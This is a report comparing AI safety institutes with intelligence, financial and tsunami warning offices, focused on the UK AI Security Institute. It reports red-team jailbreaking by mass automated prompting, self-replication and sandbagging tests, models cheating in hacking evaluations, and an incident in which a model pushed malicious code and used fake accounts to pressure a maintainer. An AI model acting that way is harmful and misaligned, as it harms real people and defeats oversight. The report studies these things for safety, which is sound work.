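# AI safety institutes, observatories and trackers as warning units

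## What a warning office does and how to recognise one

A warning office is a body whose assigned job is to tell people in authority that a harmful development may be coming, early enough for them to do something about it. The United States and its allies have run such offices inside their intelligence services since the Second World War, mainly to guard against surprise attack. No government appears to run one for advanced artificial intelligence. Some of the work falls instead to bodies that governments, international organisations and private researchers set up for other purposes:

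- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British science department, tests the most capable AI models and does research on their safety.
- The US government's centre for AI testing, which began as a safety institute, evaluates models for the federal government.
- The EU's scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models, and who may send it a formal alert.
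- The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey, by an international group of scientists, of the research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it carries.
- The OECD AI Policy Observatory collects information on national AI policies for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and keeps a monitor of AI incidents.
- Epoch AI and METR are independent research groups. Epoch AI tracks the computing power and capabilities of AI models, and METR measures how much work they can do on their own.

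Three terms recur in what these bodies publish. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the frontier models of 2023 are no longer frontier models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it will deceive the person supervising it. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stresses that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and may miss some of what a model can do. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes.

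### Why the question arises

The British institute is the main reason to ask whether any of these bodies is a warning office. The UK government founded it in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That purpose is close to the definition of warning in Proctor (2024), *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, which defines it as finding, tracking and persuasively communicating threats in time to prevent surprise or limit its effects. But ministers set up the institute as a research body with no say over the release of any model, and it still calls itself a research organisation. At the end of November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which is more typical of a warning office than of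 a laboratory.

Several people in the United States have argued for a more deliberate approach. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes that Congress fund a clearinghouse to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities, sort them and pass them on to those who have to defend against them. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) followed a dispute between the government and Anthropic over Mythos, a model whose hacking ability Anthropic, its developer, had judged hazardous. In June 2026 the government forced the company to take the model down, then let it return about two weeks later. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, thinks the two sides improvised because no standing body gave them a shared set of facts. She proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where officials and companies would exchange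 secret information. The center would do more than a warning office does, since it would also run classified evaluations and help companies design their safeguards.

### Monitoring, forecasting, warning and regulating

Much of the difficulty in judging these bodies comes from confusing four activities. Monitoring is recording what is happening. Continuous monitoring for signs of important change is a watch function, even if it never leads to a warning. Forecasting is saying what is likely. Warning is telling someone who can act that something harmful may be coming, while action can still help. Regulating is compelling people to act.

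Forecasting and warning are different tasks, though specialists do not always separate them. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, one of the founding texts of the field, refers to "accurate forecasting, or warning", while Proctor distinguishes the two more sharply. Most intelligence analysts try to reduce uncertainty and settle on the most likely outcome. A warning analyst has to keep asking what else is possible, on the assumption that surprises will happen and that the office's own picture of the world is sometimes wrong. The difference matters because most potentially devastating threats start out looking unlikely, as a senior official quoted in Davis's *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (2002) observed. A forecaster who gives such a threat a 10 per cent chance may be right, but a minister who hears "unlikely" and does nothing will be unprepared if it happens.

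Warning also needs a recipient. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, quotes Grabo's axiom that warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that it is a warning. In the later monograph, Proctor adds that the sender needs feedback on whether the message led to a decision, and complains that many offices put the bad news in a slide or a routine report and hope the right person notices. Proctor drew this doctrine from existing writings and consultations with practitioners, so it records what the profession believes without testing which warnings work. Such a test would be hard to run. Davis admits that neither the CIA's analysts nor their critics keep a tally of successful warnings, and that the lessons come mostly from failures.

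An invented case shows how a body can monitor and forecast well and still fail to warn. Suppose a public laboratory tests new AI models every three months on a mock-up of a hospital's computer network. Shutting the network down takes ten steps. In January the best model completes two of them without help, in April four, and in July six. The laboratory publishes each result promptly, and its July report includes a chart that projects all ten steps by the following January. The forecast comes true, and in February criminals shut down a dozen hospitals. The official in charge of security for the country's hospitals could have replaced the vulnerable machines in four months, but did not read the laboratory's reports. The chart was on page 60, and nobody at the laboratory had the job of calling the official.

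A warning would have been a message to that official in July saying that attacks of this kind might be possible by January and that, because the repairs take four months, the official had to decide by early September. A less certain chart would not have excused the silence. If the laboratory had put the chance at one in five, "probably not by January" would have been an honest forecast, but the warning would still have been worth sending because the repairs cost so much less than the attack.

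In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) says the release shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale, but not most AI researchers. Papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. The paper blames a lack of regular contact between officials and the people who understood the evidence. More monitoring would have done little to fix that. The paper also blames a failure of imagination, since China watchers had not considered that engineers short of advanced chips might write software to get more out of the chips they had.

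A body whose main job is something else can also issue warnings. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned governments and businesses that frontier models posed a greater risk than expected. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), they said assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date within months. But these agencies exist to protect networks, so a warning about AI and biological weapons, for example, would have to come from another body.

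Regulating is easier to tell apart from warning, because it involves force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, that would set up a regulator able to block dangerous models. It also reports that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Because this tells companies what to do, it is closer to regulating than to warning. There is a case for keeping the two separate. Hersman wants threat-sharing kept apart from punishment, arguing that companies will withhold information if it could be used to penalise them. The drawback is that an office with no power of its own depends entirely on others being willing to listen.

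### Six questions to put to each body

The following questions separate a warning office from a body that does some of the same work.

1. What is its mandate? A mandate is the task that a law, a minister, an international agreement or the body's own charter gives it. The thing to look for is a duty to warn, meaning an obligation to tell a named recipient when its staff see a danger. Permission is weaker. Proctor describes a bystander effect in intelligence agencies: where warning is everyone's job, each analyst may assume that a colleague has already raised the alarm.

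2. What can its staff see that others cannot? Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, point out that AI companies typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them at all, while testing of these internal models is voluntary and uneven. A group that works from public information will therefore tend to learn of a new capability late. The intelligence on who is trying to misuse AI sits behind another wall, of government secrecy, and a body may be on the right side of one wall and the wrong side of the other.

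3. What finding would lead it to issue a warning? Slow change is the hard case. Practitioners speak of a "creep of normalcy", in which each new reading differs so little from the last that none seems to justify an alarm. The usual defence is to fix the threshold beforehand. Rosen and Covino propose a set of indicators for AI, each tied to a response that officials have already agreed on, such as tighter export controls. A body without thresholds can still warn, but it has to argue the matter afresh each time, with the pressures of the moment bearing on the answer.

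4. Does it state a judgement, or only report evidence? An estimative judgement is an analyst's stated conclusion about what is likely, with a probability or a level of confidence, that goes beyond what the evidence proves. Scientists are often reluctant to make one, a tendency known as scientific reticence. Davis sets out why a warning analyst has to. Waiting until the evidence is solid usually means warning too late, and warning without solid evidence risks disbelief, or a reputation for crying wolf. No rule removes this trade-off, and a body that publishes only established findings has in effect chosen to be late.

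5. When does it report, and can it report off schedule? The rhythm of its reports is its cadence, and the interval between a warning and the event it concerns is the lead time. John Bird, once the senior US intelligence officer for warning, had a line on this that Proctor quotes: "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." How late is too late depends on the response. Proctor objects to definitions that fix a period such as six months to two years, because a warning about an emerging technology may bear on research and budget decisions that governments must make years ahead, whereas in a crisis a few hours may be enough. An annual report can serve the slow decisions. It is of little use for a model that appears a month after publication, unless the body can also send word in between.

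6. Who receives the message, and must they respond? The head of the US cyber security agency from 2021 to 2025, writing in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), proposed a weekly council of officials and AI companies whose assessment would go to one senior White House official, accountable for deciding what happens next. Most published reports, by contrast, go to everyone and oblige no one. Writers on warning disagree about how much to ask of the recipient. Many hold that a warning succeeds only if it persuades someone to take preventive action, and they like to cite the retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Others object that an adviser who must produce action has become an advocate for a policy. Proctor settles on a lower bar, which is that the recipient must face a distinct decision and may decide to do nothing.

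## How dedicated warning offices work

The six questions are easiest to answer for bodies that governments set up to give warnings. The three described here deal with very different dangers. American intelligence officers watched for a surprise attack that an enemy would try to hide. The European Systemic Risk Board looks for weaknesses in the financial system that can build up for years. Tsunami warning centres have minutes to decide whether an earthquake has sent a wave towards an inhabited coast.

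### American intelligence warning, 1950 to 2011

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, US intelligence agencies were still negotiating the charter of a joint committee to warn of Soviet military action. The resulting Watch Committee had a senior officer from each of the main agencies. Its permanent staff of 25, the National Indications Center, kept an officer on duty around the clock.

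*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton's insider account from the late 1950s, describes the weekly routine of a warning committee. From Friday to Monday the staff sifted incoming intelligence and drew up an agenda. Each agency held its own meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee went through the evidence for two or three hours and wrote its conclusions at the table, and on Friday a printed report went out to officials around the world. In a crisis the committee could move faster, and it sometimes got a conclusion to the White House within an hour of the call to meet.

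The staff worked from lists of indicators. Patton defines an indicator as a major step the Soviet Union would have to take before it was ready for war, and an indication as evidence that it was taking that step. The lists sorted indicators into four stages, from a long-range build-up of forces to the moves just before an attack. Detecting some of them required no secret sources. American embassy staff in Moscow might notice on their way to work that subway stations had closed and fire engines had left their usual stations, which could mean the city was preparing for air raids. One such item proved little, so the warning staff looked for patterns and used those patterns to decide what to look for next.

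Warnings varied in strength. The mildest might convey only unease. In a stronger one, analysts would add that war could be imminent if certain further things happened, and in the strongest they would say they were convinced an attack was coming. Patton thought officials should hear something at the earliest stage, even when the analysts were not convinced that war was near.

The committee's weakness was its need for agreement. CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) records years of complaints about a "least common denominator approach", in which reports contained only what every agency could accept. According to another internal CIA paper, *The Watch Committee*, the center also received some information late, some only through unofficial channels and some not at all. In March 1975 the agencies replaced the committee and the center with a staff of ten analysts under a special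 assistant to the director of central intelligence, who at the time headed both the CIA and the wider group of agencies. The new staff would send the director a monthly report, and a warning notice whenever it saw the need. It could give its own interpretation, provided it noted any major disagreement.

The Director of Central Intelligence's *National Intelligence Warning*, a directive in force from May 1979, created the post that most writers on the subject have in mind, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. This officer was to review intelligence from every source, look for interpretations that differed from the prevailing one, and recommend to the director when to warn the president. If time was short, the officer could warn the president directly and tell the director at the same time. The other national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or subject, had to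 review at least once a month any situation that might call for a warning. The directive also made everyone in every agency responsible for detecting such situations and raising the alarm.

In 1992 the director of central intelligence, Robert Gates, asked a small panel whether the warning system still made sense after the Cold War. The DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992) found that officials in the White House, the Pentagon and Congress considered the warning officer's work insightful and often ahead of events. But responsibility was spread so widely that nobody below the director was accountable for the system as a whole. The panel called the warning officer's post "a token approach", because the agencies had never supported it enough and had let it become a substitute for a warning programme of their own. It recommended making one person accountable and putting full-time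 warning analysts alongside the ordinary ones. The panel had modest expectations, since every bureaucratic solution so far had failed to last.

Intelligence leaders abolished the post in 2011 and described warning as the mission of all analysts (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018, *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*).

### A separate office or every analyst's job

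Weinbaum and colleagues give three arguments against a separate warning office: warning comes to depend on the personality of whoever holds the post, it loses contact with the regional experts who know most about each danger, and everyone else can treat it as somebody else's job. The counterargument is that if every analyst is responsible for warning, nobody is accountable when it fails. The 1992 panel found both faults in the same system, so history doesn't settle the question for either side.

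Patton faced the same choice half a century before the post disappeared. One option was to teach every intelligence officer to think about warning, which Patton compared to a highway safety campaign or "a campaign against sin". The teaching might have no effect, or it might work too well and make everyone alarmist. Patton preferred a small group of specialists who would look at everything from the warning point of view and pester their colleagues to do the same.

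*A Watchman for All Seasons*, which Euan Davis wrote after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, uses an imaginary crisis to show how a warning analyst's work differs from that of other analysts. A hostile power, Great Frusina, threatens a small neighbour that has a defence pact with the United States. The political analyst suspects that Frusina's leaders want to distract discontented groups at home. The economic analyst works out how long an invasion would take to supply, and the military analyst counts the units near the border. The warning analyst asks whether the quarrel is cover for a surprise attack on the United States, and checks how many Frusinian submarines are out of their normal waters and whether museums are moving their treasures out of the capital. Davis thinks the other analysts could and should ask this too, but only the warning analyst has no other duty to attend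 to first.

The modern argument is partly about temperament. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who have written a history of warning institutions, reject the idea that every analyst can do warning work and say that few people are good at it. Proctor replies that nobody has shown how the qualities they want, such as initiative and a willingness to be wrong, differ from those of any good analyst. Proctor thinks the difference is the warning analyst's habit of asking what else is possible, and the psychological evidence suggests that many analysts cannot easily switch to it. Proctor thus concedes a good deal to Gentry and Gordon, but does not insist on a separate office. An agency can divide the work among several offices, as long as it decides explicitly who does each part, including who takes the warning to the decision-maker.

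It is doubtful that the American agencies did that after 2011. Weinbaum and colleagues note that the 2014 national intelligence strategy mentioned warning in only one phrase. They also report that the council that had included the warning officer was testing whether some of its members needed a special adviser on warning. To them, this looked like a return to the old arrangement under another name.

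### The European Systemic Risk Board

The EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors had watched individual banks closely but missed the danger to the financial system as a whole. The board's main decision-making body consists largely of central bankers and financial supervisors, and meets at least four times a year.

*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) requires the European Systemic Risk Board to issue a warning when it identifies a significant risk to the stability of the financial system, and to recommend a remedy where appropriate. The board can address warnings and recommendations to the EU as a whole, a member state or a supervisor. Publishing them requires a separate decision by two-thirds of the votes, so a government may receive a warning that the public never sees.

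A warning does not oblige the recipient to do anything. A recommendation carries more weight because it sets a timetable, and the recipient must either act or explain why not. If the board finds the explanation inadequate, it tells the Council, where the governments of the member states meet. The board cannot impose fines or give orders, so the pressure on recipients comes from having to justify inaction to their peers.

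Besides warnings, Denmark's Systemic Risk Council can issue a milder "observation" when a risk may be building up and deserves close monitoring. Observations are always public and don't oblige anyone to act. They let the council raise concerns early without making its warnings less effective.

The European board's experience with Luxembourg shows how long the process can take. In September 2016 the board warned Luxembourg, along with seven other countries, about its housing market, where high prices and growing household debt had left borrowers exposed. Luxembourg's authorities had no legal power to limit how much people could borrow against a home. In June 2019 the board went further and recommended that Luxembourg create this power and use it. Parliament passed the necessary law that December, and from January 2021 the financial regulator capped new mortgages at between 80 and 100 per cent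 of a property's value, depending on the type of buyer.

More than four years passed between the warning and the limits, and house prices rose throughout. The board's contribution is hard to judge because the government introduced its bill in 2017, after the warning but before the recommendation. Still, the government had a specific task and a date by which to account for it, which most recipients of American intelligence warnings did not have.

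### Tsunami warning centres

Tsunami centres decide much faster, and mostly by following rules. They can do so because an earthquake's shock travels through rock far faster than the wave it causes does through the sea. The *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide*, a manual for setting up such centres, advises that a centre needs data from twelve evenly distributed seismometers to send a message within five minutes.

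The West Coast/Alaska Tsunami Warning Center's *Operations Manual* (2004) left little of the first decision to judgement. Staff issued warnings based on an earthquake's magnitude, without waiting to find out whether there was a wave. Within the centre's own area, an earthquake above magnitude 7.0 triggered a warning for every coast that a wave could reach in two hours. Above 7.5, the limit rose to three hours. Staff would therefore warn a town 150 minutes away after a magnitude 7.6 earthquake, but not after a 7.3.

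The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center has sent international alerts since 1965. According to the IOC, the UNESCO commission that coordinates the warning system, the centre traditionally based its first message on the earthquake, before using coastal sea-level gauges to confirm the tsunami and its severity. It has since added computer forecasts. Under the current procedure, it sends a first message within about ten minutes of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more. After a large earthquake, it typically sends a forecast of wave heights within half an hour to an hour.

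Each country's own warning centre then decides what to tell its population. Under model instructions for these national centres, if a forecast wave of at least one metre is less than three hours away, the centre declares a warning and the authorities evacuate the coast. Other alert levels are also tied to a response, so an official who has read the instructions in advance does not have to work out how to respond. In the *Tsunami Warning Center Reference Guide*, a "watch" means that any wave is at least two hours away and that local officials should prepare for a possible evacuation. An "information statement" means that an earthquake has happened but the centre does not expect a tsunami.

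### What they share and where they differ

All three have a written task, access to information that other organisations collect, and a known set of recipients. Each can also act between scheduled reports. They differ mainly in how they reach a decision and what happens next.

| | US warning officer, 1979–2011 | European Systemic Risk Board | Tsunami warning centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for a warning | An official's judgement, drawing on intelligence from all sources | A collective judgement by the board's members | Earthquake size, depth and location, then forecast wave height |
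| Regular rhythm | Reviews at least monthly | Meetings at least four times a year | Continuous monitoring, with a first message in minutes |
| Recipient | The director of central intelligence, the president and the National Security Council | The EU, national governments and supervisors | National warning centres, then local officials and the public |
| Expected response | None fixed in advance | None to a warning, but act or explain after a recommendation | Steps set out in advance, such as evacuation |

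Fixed thresholds save time, but they depend on knowing what the measurements mean. Tsunami scientists have many earthquakes to learn from and a physical theory linking earthquakes to waves. The Watch Committee had no past Soviet attacks on the United States to help it work out how many warning signs were too many. Patton mentions proposals for a machine that would combine all the indicators into a single "temperature" reading. The staff hesitated because much of the information was uncertain, and the weight to give each item was even more uncertain, so a single number would have hidden the guesswork.

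How quickly a warning is issued also depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Evacuating a beach for an afternoon is expensive and annoying, but people can return. A country that mobilises its army in response to a false warning may provoke the war it fears, so there is good reason for a committee to debate the evidence first.

### False alarms, vague warnings and warnings that nobody heeds

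Automatic warning systems can raise false alarms. On 3 June 1980, screens at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber force showed Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that no satellite or radar had detected a launch. A failed computer component had caused the false warning, and the same thing happened three days later. Hart and Goldwater investigated for the Senate in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Officers caught the error because they could check the screens against independent evidence from the sensors that were supposed to be feeding them.

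Other false alarms come from setting the threshold low on purpose. Many large undersea earthquakes produce no dangerous wave, so relying on magnitude alone often leads to needless evacuations. *NOAA/West Coast and Alaska Tsunami Warning Center Pacific Ocean response criteria* (2008) describes how the Alaska centre changed its rules for this reason. Staff began to consider the earthquake's depth and use precomputed threat estimates, so that warnings covered less safe coastline.

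Intelligence officers cannot always make that kind of correction, because the same evidence may precede either an exercise or an attack. Euan Davis recalls that analysts repeatedly warned about North Korea in the year before June 1950, but each time the troop movements turned out to be preparations for manoeuvres. The preparations for the real invasion looked the same, and the earlier warnings had dulled the reactions of analysts and policymakers.

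Patton believed that the Watch Committee's joint discussions protected it against false alarms, because an excitable analyst had to convince colleagues from several agencies. This is plausible, and Patton reports fewer alarmist scares as a result. But critics later blamed the same discussions for reports that said only what every agency could accept. A procedure that filters out far-fetched warnings also tends to weaken good ones.

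Warning offices can produce warnings that are too vague to act on. Several weeks before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the American warning staff reported that the Soviet Union was militarily ready to intervene if its leaders thought it necessary. Euan Davis offers this as a satisfactory example of what strategic intelligence can do. The warning was early and accurate, but it left open the most important question, whether the leaders would order an invasion. Some intelligence officers were arguing strongly that fear of world opinion would stop them, and a president could have accepted the whole warning and still expected no invasion. The DCI Task Force found that by 1992, officials who received warnings saw the intelligence agencies as divided and indecisive, though they kept using the agencies' product.

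A specific warning from a good source can also fail. Before Germany invaded in 1940, a German military source repeatedly warned the Dutch of the attack and told them each time it was postponed. The changing dates irritated officials in The Hague and made them disbelieve the source. According to Euan Davis, after the last warning the deputy head of Dutch intelligence telephoned the German military attaché for reassurance, was reassured by the attaché's wife, and went home a few hours before the attack.

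Responsibility is harder to assign in recent cases. Weinbaum and colleagues describe a familiar dispute over Russia's seizure of Crimea and the rise of Islamic State. Intelligence officials said they had warned policymakers, who had not listened. Some policymakers replied that the warnings had come too late to act on, or that they had no feasible response. Both accounts may be right, but each side has an interest in defending its own.

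Grabo, a senior researcher for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, thought that warning had failed more often for lack of political understanding than for lack of military evidence. The 1992 panel likewise blamed the major failures of the previous fifty years on the agencies' inability to draw a clear judgement from scattered reports, and found that none was rooted in missing information. Richard Betts, a political scientist, doubted that anyone could neatly separate intelligence failures from policy failures. As Proctor quotes the argument, "the personnel can be segregated, but the functions cannot." Gentry would count an ignored warning as a failure of national security as a whole. Erik Dahl, who studied the warnings before the COVID-19 pandemic, wants analysts to push harder when they think nobody is listening. None of them says how much pushing is too much, and an analyst who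 pushes on every occasion will soon recreate the problem of 1950.

A warning can also reach the wrong people. On 26 December 2004 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected an earthquake off Sumatra and within about 15 minutes sent a bulletin to the countries it served. Staff had underestimated the earthquake, but they correctly reported that it did not threaten Pacific coasts. The Indian Ocean had no warning system, and the centre had no established contacts there to alert. The waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka, where they killed more than 30,000 people.

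## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government it would need to warn, but its staff can test an unreleased AI model only if the company that built it agrees. This is the opposite of the Pacific centre's problem in 2004. For almost three years the leading companies usually agreed, but in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to hold back access.

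### From minimising surprise to informing governments

The institute's first mission, to minimise surprise, was a reaction to ChatGPT. In the foreword to the founding paper of November 2023, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the chatbot's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government asked the institute to test advanced models, research safety, and help companies, governments and the public exchange information. Ministers expected the tests to act as an "early warning system" for some of the worst risks.

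The paper included few of the other parts of a warning system. Companies would share information voluntarily. Staff were to share their findings "appropriately" with a long list of recipients and pass information to a risk unit in the science department, but the paper did not specify which findings would require them to alert someone, or whom they should alert.

In February 2025 Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would gain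 a criminal misuse team that worked with the Home Office, and it would test models from any country.

The claim that nothing had really changed was too strong. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the previous prime minister had asked the institute to study the manipulation of public opinion and bias in public services, and the 2023 paper lists societal impacts among its four testing priorities. But critics also overstated the change. Fortune also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be working on AI that escapes human control, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes it as focused only on security risks. A month after that article, the institute published results on loss of control, political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

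On the government's website, the AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The same page correctly places it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided the work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among other departments, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute as having moved to the Cabinet Office. The institute's own website still named the science department in the autumn of 2026.

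When the institute's mission changed, the main loss for warning was the emphasis on timeliness. Anyone could check the first mission by asking whether a development in AI had caught the government off guard. The institute could fulfil its present mission with an excellent study even if it arrived six months too late.

The changes also brought benefits. The current mission at least specifies an audience, governments, whereas the old one referred to the UK and humanity. The turn to security brought staff closer to people with secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI. Adam Beaumont, interim director until August 2026, had been the AI chief of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont then returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who had helped to set up the institute,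 became director, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. The move to the Cabinet Office also gave the institute a shorter route to the prime minister, who, unlike a science minister, can give orders to health, defence and policing at once. But being so close to the prime minister may make it harder for the institute to publish something the prime minister would rather not hear.

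### How the institute tests models

A company usually gives the staff access through an API, which lets them send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Sometimes they get access before release, or with safeguards that are weaker than or different from the ones the public will get. They often cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), so they may miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out.

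The simplest tests are sets of questions that software marks. Two of these, on biology and chemistry, have more than 280 open-ended questions each. The institute keeps them private because published questions could end up in the training data for new models, which could then score well by having seen the answers. Specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set, which gave the staff a human baseline for the models.

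In harder tests, a model has to carry out a task, such as writing a full laboratory procedure or breaking into a "cyber range", a network of computers built to resemble a real target. The institute also runs experiments with people. In one, non-experts tried to write a procedure for viral recovery, a laboratory technique for producing live virus. The odds of writing a workable procedure were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet.

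A separate team attacks the safeguards that are supposed to stop a model from helping criminals. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team asking a model how to make a lethal mixture. When the model refused, the team used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

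The results go to three audiences. The AI Security Institute tells companies about weaknesses so that they can fix them. It says on its website that it also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about emerging capabilities and risks. The public gets less, because details of the most dangerous tests would help people who want to do harm. Most of what the staff tell ministers is also private, though the public letter to the prime minister in November 2026 was a notable exception. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the institute gives warnings, and it may do so more often than its publications suggest.

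### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute had tested models for two years when it released its first public assessment of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on research covering more than 30 frontier models, and its main figures show steep increases.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
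| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Tasks needed for self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

The third row is a time horizon, which the report estimates doubled about every eight months. At that pace, models would go from managing one-hour tasks to managing eight-hour tasks in two years. The institute gave eight months as an upper bound, and its later tests found a shorter doubling time.

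The self-replication figure comes from 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet without permission, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. A 60 per cent pass rate does not mean a 60 per cent chance of escaping, because the model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four independent steps and it had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The tests were also simplified versions of the real tasks, and the best models were weakest at the last steps, copying themselves onto a new machine and staying there.

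The staff had also not seen a model try to replicate without being told to. They had looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, because hidden abilities could make a dangerous trend look flat. An automated search of more than 2,700 records of past tests found no model reasoning about sandbagging, though a few noticed that they were in a test and behaved differently. The search might have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons.

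The report's measures can overstate or understate what models can do. Success in a simplified test may not carry over to a real network, where delays and costs can hinder an attack. The staff also did not always give models as much computing time as a well-funded attacker could. In one trial, they spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, and the same model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

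The report covers what models can do and how easily people can get round their safeguards, but it doesn't set out to measure how many criminals are trying or how well their likely targets are defended. It also doesn't name the models in its own results, so readers can't tell which company has the weakest safeguards, although the gap between models was large. An expert needed ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

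For someone preparing for an attack, the most useful number may be how far open models lag behind closed ones. According to outside data used by the institute, open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, were four to eight months behind the best closed models. This gives a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, they might have until some time between May and September before criminals could use a comparable model with no company watching. The report calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" but doesn't specify who should do what before it runs out.

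### What it published in 2026, and how often

The institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the report. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its posts up to 26 October 2026, contains no second edition. Ten months is a long gap by the report's own figures, because if the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete doubles every eight months, it grows almost two and a half times in that period.

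The institute published its third progress report in February 2024 and its fourth that May, and then the series stopped. A review of the institute's first year followed in November 2024, and another annual review in December 2025.

Shorter posts are much more frequent. The list has 41 between 2 February and 26 October 2026, or about one a week, but they come irregularly, with only two in the nine weeks after 23 July. Many announce partnerships or release software for other testers. Four evaluate a single new model: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute published no verdict on several other important new models.

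Some of the posts also affect how far to trust the earlier figures. A July post reports that models cheated in all of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability. Another shows that raising the limit on computing power changes both how capable the models look and how fast the frontier seems to move. A doubling time therefore depends partly on how much computing power the testers allow.

The institute can publish off schedule, and did so after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, models in a hacking evaluation took action against real people outside the test. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the worst case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed. The institute published an incident report, tightened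 its security, and then reconstructed the test to find out why the model had acted this way.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often persuaded itself, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour. The incident was embarrassing for an AI safety body, but it also gave the staff early evidence of a problem that anyone who runs such models unsupervised might face. The public had the incident report within weeks and the explanation after about three months.

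### The access dispute of September and October 2026

In early August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was pleased with the voluntary system. He told Reuters that the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that only the United States could match this. Sandle reported that Narayan would consider regulation if the arrangement stopped protecting the public.

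The first failure came within a month, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. This had never happened with a major model, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not publicly explain why, but its announcement said that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

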